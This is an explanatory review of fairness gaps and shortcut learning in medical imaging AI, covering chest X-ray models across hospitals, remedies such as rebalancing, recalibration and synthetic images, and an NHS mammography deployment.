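Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some models trained with GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap while keeping about the same AUROC, and similar improvements appeared for other labels and attributes. Models with smaller gaps in missed illness usually had smaller gaps in false alarms too.

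The researchers also trained models on photographs of the eye and skin. A model for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, had a 43-point gap in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. The same methods could reduce this gap with little loss of AUROC. The skin models had gaps below 2 points even before these methods were applied.

Differences in prevalence explain part of the gaps on chest X-rays. When the researchers balanced the test images by age, race and disease, the racial gap for "No Finding" shrank, as it had when Glocker and colleagues resampled their test patients. Significant gaps remained for other combinations of label and attribute.

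For "No Finding", models with more equal error rates between groups (smaller fairness gaps) tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the fairness gap and the difference in calibration error was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The researchers used the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins, compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the differences.

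The conflict was so strong for age because the labels in the training data differ greatly between age groups. In MIMIC-CXR, 64% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labelled "No Finding", compared with 23% of those from patients aged 80 or over. A model that detects age and uses these frequencies therefore starts with odds of being healthy that are about six times higher for the younger group than for the older one. Its scores are accurate on average, but it misses more illness in younger patients. Training that removes the age information can even out the error rates, but the scores then understate how often younger patients are healthy and overstate how often older patients are.

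This matters most if doctors read the score as a probability. The fairer "No Finding" models also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a measure of how many of the model's positive results are correct across different thresholds. Equalizing error rates can therefore worsen other measures of performance even when AUROC stays the same.

### AUROC transferred more reliably than fairness

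The researchers then tested the Boston models on the merged images from the five other datasets. For every combination of label and attribute, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC on the external images, but fairness gaps were less predictable.

| Correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere | Combinations of label and attribute |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
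| Weakly positive (below 0.5) | 3 |
| More strongly positive | 8 |

For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that performed most equally for Black women and White men in Boston tended to perform less equally for them on the external images.

These correlations show whether the models kept roughly the same order at the new hospital, not whether their gaps stayed the same size. If every model's gap doubled, the correlation could still be 0.98. Likewise, a high correlation for AUROC doesn't mean the models were as accurate as before.

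The researchers identified the models that offered the best compromises between accuracy and fairness on the Boston images, meaning that no other model was both fairer and more accurate. When the task was to detect an enlarged heart and fairness was compared between racial groups, many of these models were no longer among the best compromises on images from other hospitals.

The pneumothorax prevalences that Yang and colleagues report for Boston and Stanford do not support the idea that fairness fails because the disease is more common in one group in Boston but in the other group elsewhere.

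| Label and groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion: aged 18–40 / 80 or over | 8.1% / 31.0% | 27.0% / 44.2% |
| Pneumothorax: Black women / White men | 1.5% / 4.4% | 4.7% / 9.2% |

In both rows, the same group has more disease at both hospitals, yet fairness transferred in only one. Differences in who has a chest drain might contribute to the pneumothorax result, but the researchers did not examine drains.

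Chance may also partly explain the correlation of −0.50. The Boston test set has 5,027 images of Black women, and at the reported prevalence only about 75 of them would show a pneumothorax. The reported p-value implies that the correlation comes from about 30 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.72 to −0.18. That interval is too narrow, because all the models were tested on the same few images and their errors were not independent. The general finding that fairness transfers unreliably is more secure than any single negative correlation because it rests on 16 combinations.

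An age gap in the merged external data may also partly be a gap between hospitals, as in the pooled results of *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Stanford and Alicante supplied about 98% of the external images from patients aged 80 or over, but less than 60% of those from patients aged 18 to 40. Most of the remaining younger patients came from NIH. The comparisons by race avoid this problem because Stanford's is the only external dataset that records race, but this also limits them to one new hospital.

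All 16 correlations are based on models trained in Boston, and models trained elsewhere might show a different pattern. The researchers did not test the eye and skin models at other hospitals, so the evidence on transfer comes from chest X-rays alone.

### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any images from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first discarded models whose AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models from Boston data alone. They compared the chosen model's fairness gap at the new hospital with the smallest gap any of the models achieved there, which a developer could know only with hindsight.

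In a comparison across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, picking the model whose features predicted the attribute least accurately worked better than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods compared, DANN had the smallest average gaps at the new hospitals.

The smallest internal gap is a poor guide to equal performance at new hospitals, for two plausible reasons. If a developer compares many models, the one with the smallest measured gap may rank first partly by chance, because of which patients were in the test set. A model can also have equal error rates in Boston because the effects of several group-related cues happen to cancel out there, and they may not cancel out elsewhere. A model that extracts little information about the group has fewer such cues, though it could still rely on signs of which machine took the image, if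 one group is imaged on that machine more often.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison between the two rules suggests. The researchers probably applied their test to 1,000 random resamples of the results for each rule, because the test could not produce such a small value from 42 combinations. If so, the p-value implies that the rule based on attribute encoding did better in about 76% of pairs of resamples. A similar rule that measured encoding by AUROC did better in about 59%. These figures favour choosing the model with the least encoding, but they are not conclusive. Only eight of the 42 combinations involve race, all at Stanford.

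In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT news report on the work, Trafton describes removing the attribute as slightly better than methods such as GroupDRO. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, recommends in the report that hospitals test any outside model on their own patients and, if they have enough data, train their own models.

In Boston, too, models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. But a correlation across models doesn't prove that encoding caused the gaps. The models differed in training method and technical settings, and a setting that limits how much a network learns could reduce both its encoding of age and its age gap. The researchers removed the least trained networks by excluding models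 with an AUROC below 0.7, but the remaining models could still differ in how much they learned. The experiment by Brown and colleagues is better evidence about what causes the gaps. In it, models with the same amount of age information were either fair or very unfair, depending on the training data.

Later studies also suggest caution about encoding. Gupta and colleagues found some of the largest gaps where encoding was weakest. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that removing demographic information can create new bias, although its CheXpert experiment did not involve a move to another hospital.

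*On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* also reports that a smaller fairness gap at the training hospital often does not carry over to other hospitals. It is an earlier account of the same project, so it is not an independent replication.

### Breaking down a gap at a new hospital

An external gap can be left over from the training hospital or arise because the move affects one group more than the other. Yang and colleagues separate the two with simple arithmetic. For each group, the error rate at the new hospital equals the old error rate plus the change:

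women's new rate = women's old rate + change for women
men's new rate = men's old rate + change for men

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

In the earlier two-machine example, the model missed 24% of ill patients in both groups at the training hospital. At the new hospital, it missed 19% in group A and 29% in group B. Half of this 10-point gap comes from the 5-point improvement in group A, and the other half from the 5-point worsening in group B.

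The researchers applied this to an ordinary "No Finding" model trained on CheXpert (Stanford) and tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston), the reverse of the main experiment. At Stanford, the model called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the model missed illness more often in women, by 3.2 points.

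The printed figures do not quite add up. The paper gives the Stanford gap as −0.1 points, and −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.0, not 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if nearly all the figures were at the edge of their rounding ranges. More likely, the researchers subtracted women's rate from men's at Stanford and men's from women's in Boston, since a Stanford gap of +0.1 makes the sum exactly 3.2. The conclusion is the same either way, because the Stanford gap was not statistically significant and almost all of the Boston gap arose from the move.

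The calculation shows which groups' error rates changed but not why. About 10% of Stanford images and 40% of Boston images have the label "No Finding", but a difference in prevalence alone would not change the false positive rates at a fixed threshold. So unless the threshold changed, the images, the mix of illnesses or the meaning of the labels must also have changed.

The threshold may well have changed. The researchers describe choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score separately for each dataset, which may include the external datasets. Where "No Finding" is more common, that threshold tends to give more images this label, which would raise the false positive rate for both sexes. If this happened, part of the increase came from the new threshold, and a hospital that kept the Stanford threshold might see a different gap.

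The researchers repeated the breakdown for other labels and attributes. In each case, the move affected the two groups differently, and this difference contributed substantially to the gap between them at the new hospitals. Training for equality at the first hospital doesn't directly address that difference.

### When several things change at once

Each fairness measure carries over to a new hospital under a different condition, and Schrouff and colleagues set out these conditions using causal diagrams. False negative and false positive rates stay equal between groups if the ill patients and the healthy patients in each group produce the same range of images as before, which is the condition in Asiaee and Aryan's theorem. Shares of positive results stay equal if each group as a whole produces the same range of images. The overall error rate for a given image stays the same if that image indicates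 the same probability of disease at both hospitals.

If only the mix of ages changes, the first two conditions hold. When the patients, the prevalence of disease and the images all change, all three conditions may fail. The skin cases from Colombia were an example of such a compound shift.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether correcting a model at the first site would help at the second. They used hospital records instead of images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about X-ray models. Their model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on data from a Boston hospital's general intensive care units (17,641 patients) and tested it on data from the same hospital's cardiac units (10,442 patients).

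The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac units. An unchanged gap is therefore not enough to show that fairness transferred, because the model may be less accurate for different patients in the new setting.

The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it grew to 11.4 points, and the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Their tests showed that patients in the two kinds of unit differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. The model was not given the reason for admission, which probably influenced all of these.

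Correcting an imaging model can backfire in the same way. In the earlier example with age as the cue, the ordinary model missed 11% of ill older patients and 37% of ill younger ones. Suppose the developer equalises these rates by requiring the same evidence from both groups. At a new hospital, the exposure settings give poorer contrast in older patients, so the average evidence among the ill ones falls from 2 to 1.5.

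| Missed illness | Older, training hospital | Younger, training hospital | Older, new hospital | Younger, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 11% | 37% | 24% | 37% |
| Corrected model | 28% | 28% | 46% | 28% |

At the training hospital, the correction closes a 26-point gap. At the new hospital, the corrected model has an 18-point gap, while the ordinary model has a gap of only 13 points. The ordinary model's low threshold for older patients had partly protected them against the poorer images. With a different change, such as poorer contrast in younger patients, the correction would have helped. The developer can't tell which will happen without information about the new hospital.

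### Failures hidden in a good external average

Internal and external AUROC are highly correlated, which seems to suggest that developers can at least use internal results to pick the model that will be most accurate externally. Researchers have seen this pattern for many kinds of image and call it "accuracy on the line". Some infer from it that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice, since a model that relied on them should do better internally and worse externally.

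Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the pattern holds throughout an external dataset. They trained 1,800 models to separate X-rays with a finding from those with none, using CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, then tested them on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR. Across models, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86.

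The researchers next searched for a large set of external images on which the relationship reversed:

1. Record whether each model classifies each external image correctly.
2. Give every image a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted images.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between internal and external accuracy as low as possible, while keeping the number of selected images close to a chosen total.
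4. Check the result on models that played no part in the selection.

On one set of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that the models that did best internally tended to do worse than the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how both correlations can be true. Suppose one model is correct on 70% of these images and 60% of the rest, while a second model, which is more accurate on internal data, is correct on 68% and 80%. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 71% compared with 68%, even though it is less accurate on these images, which come from more than three quarters of the patients.

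A search through so many images might find such a set by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. Randomly chosen sets of images kept the strong positive correlation. Sets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the reversal doesn't simply reflect difficult cases. The reversal weakened but persisted when the researchers selected images using some families of network and tested the result on others.

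These checks make a pure accident unlikely, but they do not prove that shortcuts caused the reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) suggests that wrong labels in the training data may also contribute. In experiments with coloured digits, internal and external accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong. When many were wrong and the networks had trained long enough to memorise them, models with higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy. The digits also contained a misleading colour cue, so wrong labels may make a shortcut more harmful rather than cause the reversal on their own. The chest X-ray datasets also contain many wrong labels, so the same could happen with them, but the experiments did not include medical images.

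The selected X-rays differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices, which fits the earlier evidence on chest drains. Salaudeen and colleagues also report that the more accurate models did worse on patients with pleural disease. However, they report that 68% of the selected images were labelled "Pleural Other" and 39% were labelled "No Finding". These can't both be shares of the same images, because an image can't have both labels and the figures add up to 107%.

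The study measured overall accuracy and did not compare how often illness was missed in different patient groups. Because the selected images differ in patient sex and race, choosing the model with the best average performance on external data could put one group at a disadvantage. To find out, a hospital would need the error rates for each group among its own patients.

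## Trials of remedies: removing the cue, retraining and recalibrating

If a shortcut causes a model's errors, correcting for it should reduce them, so trying a remedy also tests whether the shortcut is the cause. The test is good only if the remedy changes little else, because one that also gives the model more images or a better classifier could reduce errors for another reason.

Developers can change the images a model learns from, the features it extracts, or only the final step that turns features into a score.

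### Splitting a model's features

Feature disentanglement aims to store information about the disease and information about the cue in separate parts of a model. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions on CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the disease and the patient's sex as the cue. Their network reduces each X-ray to four numbers. One pair of numbers feeds an effusion classifier and the other pair feeds a sex classifier. Training lowers

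classification loss + λ × dependence between the two pairs

The versions measure dependence differently. With distance correlation, the training program calculates how far apart every two images in a batch are in each pair of numbers. The penalty is high if images that are far apart in one pair tend to be far apart in the other, and zero only if the pairs are independent. Another version trains a second network to estimate the mutual information, which is how much knowing one pair reduces uncertainty about the other.

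A version based on maximum mean discrepancy did poorly. Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but a simpler explanation may be that their formula compares the overall distributions of the two pairs. If both pairs were identical for every image, the penalty would be about zero, even though each pair would completely determine the other.

The researchers selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. This gives an odds ratio of 361 between sex and effusion, far above the ratios found naturally between drains and pneumothorax. They also tried simple rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations until all four combinations of sex and effusion are equally common. The table shows results on test images with no link between sex and effusion, and on others with the link reversed. The last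 column gives the accuracy of predicting sex from the two numbers meant for effusion. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial removal of sex | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
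| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing when the link with sex was reversed, and correcting the link recovered most of the lost performance, so the model had been using sex as a shortcut. Rebalancing worked almost as well as the best disentanglement methods, although it left much information about sex in the features. That information no longer helped the model make predictions, as in the balanced-data experiment by Brown and colleagues.

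Disentanglement may add more in other settings. One test used eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue. When the link between the pattern and the label was reversed, AUROC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation, a disentanglement method. However, the rebalanced models' results varied widely between training runs.

All the effusion images came from CheXpert, so the experiment tested a change in one correlation rather than a move to another hospital. The methods also require the cue to be known and labelled in the training data. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to a different shortcut once developers block the one they know about.

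### The case against removing demographic information

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that developers should not aim to remove all information about a patient's group. It replaces a 2023 preprint by Petersen and colleagues that questioned whether demographically invariant models are fair. A model's features are invariant if they have the same distribution in every group, so no probe could identify a patient's group from them.

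A classifier that uses only invariant features must label the same share of each group positive, so it will make errors if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in group A and 10 of 100 in group B are ill, and the model labels 20 in each group positive. Even if it ranks patients perfectly within each group, it misses 10 of the 30 ill patients in group A and raises false alarms for 10 of the 90 healthy patients in group B. In general, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 20 percentage points. A perfect model would label 30% of group A and 10% of group B positive, so its output would carry some information about the group.

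A less strict goal is to make features the same across groups separately for ill and healthy patients, which is the aim of CDANN, the label-conditional form of adversarial training. This produces equal false negative and false positive rates, which stay equal if only prevalence changes. But it conflicts with calibration when prevalence differs between groups, and it can hide real differences in severity. If effusions are usually larger in group A than in group B, the model still has to give ill patients in both groups the same range of features, so the same score would indicate a larger effusion in group A.

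The researchers tested both goals on CheXpert with models that detect an enlarged heart and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). They deleted half the images of women with each condition from the training and test data. As a result, 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's showed oedema. They then used a method called fair normalising flows to make the features of men and women overlap.

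In the table, the calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk is from the observed frequency of disease. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Condition and method | Disease AUROC | Sex probe AUROC | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, ordinary training | 0.839 | 0.978 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Oedema, same features for both sexes | 0.830 | 0.623 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
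| Oedema, same features among the ill and among the healthy | 0.834 | 0.596 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.848 | 0.978 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Enlarged heart, same features for both sexes | 0.840 | 0.644 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Enlarged heart, same features among the ill and among the healthy | 0.844 | 0.617 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The new bias on CheXpert was in calibration. Judging from the reported figures, the oedema model that used the same features for both sexes predicted an average risk of about 27% for women and 28% for men, overstating women's risk by about 7 percentage points and understating men's by about 3.

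The gap in error rates became smaller, which seems to count against the paper's argument. But the best result for oedema came at a medium strength of removal, where the gap was 1.9 points, and the gap grew again to 4.8 points at the strongest setting. The enlarged-heart models followed the same pattern. This would make sense if the ordinary models used more information about sex than they needed and strong removal also removed information they needed. There is clearer evidence from outside medicine that removal can widen the gap. In models predicting occupation from Dutch census records, it rose from 5 to 31 points.

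The importance of the calibration gap depends on where the model is used. The researchers created most of the difference in oedema prevalence between men and women by deleting images, and they kept that difference in the test data. If men and women at another hospital had oedema equally often, similar average predicted risks for both sexes would be appropriate. The experiment did not include another hospital, so it shows the harm from invariance when the training correlation persists, but not the possible benefit when it disappears.

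The researchers also found that adversarial training did not remove sex from the features. A probe still recovered it with an AUROC of 0.95, although the oedema models had an average gap in error rates of only 3.3 points. A small gap after adversarial training therefore does not show that sex has been removed. In a smaller comparison, with one training run per setting, methods that hid sex almost completely from the features lowered the oedema AUROC from 0.84 to about 0.75–0.83. A model that gave every patient the same score also passed the invariance test, since its output contained no information about sex or disease.

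### Recalibrating each drain group

Unlike the remedies described so far, which change what a network learns, Kina and Petersen's method corrects only the network's scores. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax on 2,307 CheXpert images, in which 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy patients had a chest drain. The model's AUROC was 0.995 in a test on ill patients with drains and healthy patients without them, where the drain indicated the right answer. It was 0.226 in a test on ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them, where the drain was misleading.

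They then recalibrated the scores in four steps:

1. Divide a separate set of labelled images by whether the patient has a drain.
2. Weight the images so that pneumothorax is equally common in both groups.
3. For each group, fit a curve that converts the model's score into a probability.
4. For each new patient, apply the curve that matches the patient's drain status.

Recalibration applies the earlier correction for a change in prevalence, with the same target prevalence for patients with and without a drain. If half of all the training patients had a pneumothorax, the training odds of pneumothorax were 3 with a drain and 1/3 without one. An ideally calibrated model would therefore give a patient with a drain nine times the odds of a patient without one who had the same signs of disease. Recalibration removes this ninefold difference. AUROC became about 0.73 in both tests.

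The result suggests that the network had also learned real signs of pneumothorax. The recalibration curves rise with the model's score, so they shift the two drain groups relative to each other without changing the order of patients within each group. If the network had recognised only drains, all patients in a group would have had the same score, and recalibration would have produced an AUROC of 0.5.

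A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose the remaining evidence follows bell curves, as in the two-machine example, and separates ill from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.73. Multiplying the odds by nine for everyone with a drain would then give AUROCs of about 0.99 and 0.12 in the two tests, fairly close to the 0.995 and 0.226 that the researchers measured.

Some of the remaining features may not be signs of a collapsed lung, because healthy and ill patients with drains may differ in their other tubes or in older lung damage, and a network could use those differences. Kina and Petersen did not train a comparison model on data without the link between drains and disease, so it is unclear how much diagnostic information the shortcut had displaced.

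The test set had only 100 images. If they were divided equally among the four combinations of drain and disease, each AUROC is based on 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, and an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The small reported spread comes from repeated training runs on the same test images, so it does not include this uncertainty. The improvement from 0.226 is still too large to be due to chance.

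A hospital would also need to know whether each new patient has a drain. Setting thresholds by X-ray view is easier because the image file usually records the view. CheXpert does not record drains, so Kina and Petersen trained another network to find them and kept only its most confident answers. A hospital would have to deal with the doubtful cases too. If the system overlooked a drain, it would multiply that patient's odds by three when it should have divided them by three, making them nine times too high.

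The correction was less even with two frozen foundation models. With MedSigLIP, AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.757 where the drain was helpful and rose from 0.568 to 0.874 where it was misleading. Recalibration may have overcorrected, so that having a drain now lowered a patient's score too much.

Kina and Petersen propose calibration to a common prevalence as a general fairness goal, which avoids the usual conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Ignoring the difference in prevalence makes sense when comparing patients with and without a drain, but between age groups it could discard a real difference in risk.

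### Replacing the final classifier

In last-layer retraining, developers freeze a trained network's features, discard its final layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which the cue and the disease are unrelated. They need to know whether the cue is present in each of those images, but not in images from new patients.

In Kina and Petersen's drain benchmark, this method reached an AUROC of 0.81 where the drain was helpful but only 0.45 where it was misleading, with large differences between runs. Because recalibration worked, they conclude that the main problem was the final classifier, not the features. The weak result for retraining fits this conclusion less well, because a new classifier should have been able to use any diagnostic features that remained. However, the balanced set may have been too small to learn from.

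They also tried a training penalty on differences in average score between patients with and without drains, calculated separately for the ill and the healthy. It worked better than the other training methods they compared. However, equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports that a similar penalty on the Dutch census data made the averages equal but did not shrink the gap in error rates.

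Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced the last layer of a CheXpert model with XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The new classifier detects four findings and has about 20,000 adjustable values, compared with about 8 million in the full network. For effusion in women, they report these rates of missed cases:

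| Patients | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Asian women | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Black women | 15.4% | 14.3% |

The largest gap between racial groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points, mostly because the model missed fewer effusions in White and Black women. These changes are small, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few images of Black patients. They also say they chose thresholds to detect more than 95% of effusions, but the rates in the table do not match this unless they chose the thresholds on other images.

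Mottez and colleagues report that gaps by sex, age and race were smallest when they combined the new classifier with active learning, which repeatedly adds the images with the least certain predictions to the training set. This was true on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which come from different hospitals. But they measured the gaps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence, so part of a gap can come from differences in prevalence alone. For an enlarged heart, random guessing would score about 0.18 in Black patients and 0.12 in White patients, the shares of their CheXpert images with that label.

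The method also doesn't target a particular cue. If a more flexible classifier reduces a gap between patient groups, the original classifier may have used a shortcut, or it may have been too simple to recognise how disease looks in some patients.

### Adding synthetic images

Developers can also add generated images to the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on 201,055 CheXpert images. They used it to create X-rays with chosen findings, combined these with the real images, and trained a classifier on both to detect five findings. They tested the classifier on other CheXpert images and on 17,723 NIH images.

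On the NIH images, the average AUROC was 5.2% higher in relative terms than with ordinary training, and the gap in AUROC between men and women was 44.6% smaller. On CheXpert, the gap between racial groups was 31.7% smaller. The NIH data do not record race, so it is unknown whether this improvement would carry over to those images. Relative figures can make small changes look large. For example, a 44.6% reduction would turn a gap of 0.020 into 0.011.

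It isn't clear why the sex gap shrank. The reported chest X-ray results come from a generator that received only the diagnosis, so the researchers had not deliberately balanced men and women for each disease. Jia and colleagues point out that generating images from the disease alone reproduces the correlations in the original data. If most training images of pneumothorax contain a drain, most generated ones probably will too.

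In the 2023 preprint of their study, Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images show more typical examples of each disease and so reduce reliance on spurious correlations. In tests on skin photographs, a model's features differed on average 18.6% less between datasets when it was trained with synthetic images than with conventional image alterations. This indirect evidence fits their explanation but does not identify a cue that the model stopped using.

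In the most unbalanced version of the skin experiment, where the US training data contained at most 100 images from the less common sex, the researchers did generate extra images by sex as well as condition. On Australian images, the model's detection rate for high-risk conditions rose by 63.5% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia, so the result is more relevant to a developer who already has images from the new hospital than to one who has none. The chest X-ray experiment used no NIH images in training.

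Synthetic images can introduce a new shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that a network can recognise them by their contrast, so if developers generate images mainly of ill patients, a classifier could learn to associate a synthetic appearance with disease. Ktena and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping each disease as common among the synthetic images as among the real ones.

Jia and colleagues designed their CIPHER system to give more control over what the added images change. It generates some images from the disease alone and others from the disease together with patient attributes. It also edits real X-rays, changing either the patient's attributes or the disease and altering the rest of the image as little as possible. They trained classifiers on 14,138 Stanford images and an equal number of synthetic ones, then tested them on other Stanford images and on 8,347 from Boston. They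 used only back-to-front images.

The table compares all four kinds of synthetic image with disease-only images. Each figure is the difference between the highest and lowest group AUROCs, calculated from the changes and percentages that Jia and colleagues report.

| Groups and test hospital | Disease-only images | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Seven age groups, Stanford | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Four racial groups, Stanford | 0.040 | 0.027 |
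| Seven age groups, Boston | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| Four racial groups, Boston | 0.064 | 0.036 |

The average AUROC rose by only 0.003 at Stanford and 0.001 at Boston. Fairness improved more at the new hospital than at the original one, unlike in many of the results in the study by Yang and colleagues. But these fairness gains are relative to training with disease-only synthetic images, and may be different relative to training with real images alone.

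Chance may also account for part of the change. In the audit of 117 models, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.046 on MIMIC-CXR. The racial gaps in the table are about that large, although the two studies used different images.

Training on simpler alterations of real images, called image augmentation, may also help. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder for AI to detect.

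### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What developers must know | Tested at another hospital? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Sex of training patients | No | AUROC with the link reversed rose from 0.46 to 0.84 |
| Rebalancing with disentanglement | Sex of training patients | No | AUROC with the link reversed rose from 0.46 to 0.85 |
| Same features for both sexes | Sex of training patients | No | For oedema, error gap fell from 10.2 to 4.8 points; calibration gap rose from 1.3 to 10.1 |
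| Same features among the ill and among the healthy | Sex of training patients | No | For oedema, error gap fell from 10.2 to 1.6 points; calibration gap rose from 1.3 to 7.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Drain status in a small balanced set | No | AUROC with a misleading drain rose from 0.23 to 0.45 |
| Recalibration to a common prevalence | Drain status in a validation set and for every new patient | No | AUROC with a misleading drain rose from 0.23 to 0.73 |
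| Decision trees on frozen features | Sex, age and race, for tuning | Yes, Boston | Racial gap in missed effusions among women fell from 2.3 to 1.0 points |
| Images generated from the diagnosis | No patient attributes | Yes, NIH | Sex gap in AUROC at NIH fell by 44.6% |
| Four kinds of generated and edited image | Age, sex and race of training patients | Yes, Boston | Racial gap in AUROC at Boston fell from about 0.064 to 0.036 |

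The rebalancing and recalibration tests are the best evidence that a shortcut caused the errors, because each corrected one known cue and AUROC recovered. But both tests used images from a single dataset with a correlation that researchers had deliberately introduced. When researchers tested remedies at other hospitals, they changed many things at once, so a smaller gap in errors between patient groups there doesn't show what caused the gap.

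Those external tests also compared groups mainly by how well the model ranked patients, whereas *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compared them by rates of missed illness. The tests therefore might not have detected a difference between groups in missed illness at the threshold a hospital uses.

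## Systems in clinical use: new scanners, shifting recall rates and missing subgroup data

Most of the models described so far are used only in research. The best evidence on commercial systems comes from breast cancer screening, where programmes record which machine took each image and which women were later found to have cancer.

These programmes monitor the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests. Most recalled women don't have cancer, so a sudden rise usually means more false alarms.

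### Google's mammography system in the NHS

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Most of the images dated from 2015 and 2016. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and the researchers compared the system with the first reader.

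The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2%. Both detection rates look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and also counted cancers that appeared after the screening visit. When they counted only cancers found at that visit, the system detected 91.3% and had an AUROC of 0.978.

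The system performed similarly on machines from three manufacturers but differently on two models from one of them, Hologic. It recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. With samples this large, chance can't explain the difference. But the machine may not account for all of it, because the researchers set a separate decision threshold for each service and the two groups of women may also have differed.

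They then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London from November 2023 to February 2024. In this silent trial, the system read 9,266 cases but did not affect anyone's care. Its recall rate was much higher than expected, and the researchers reset the thresholds after about two weeks.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
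| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met it, but the AI's rate at service 2 was still more than 5 points above the first reader's.

The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older images when the researchers defined cancer the same way. The system therefore still ranked the images well, and the main problem was where the threshold was set. However, the trial included only 73 cancers, so it could have missed a small decline in AUROC.

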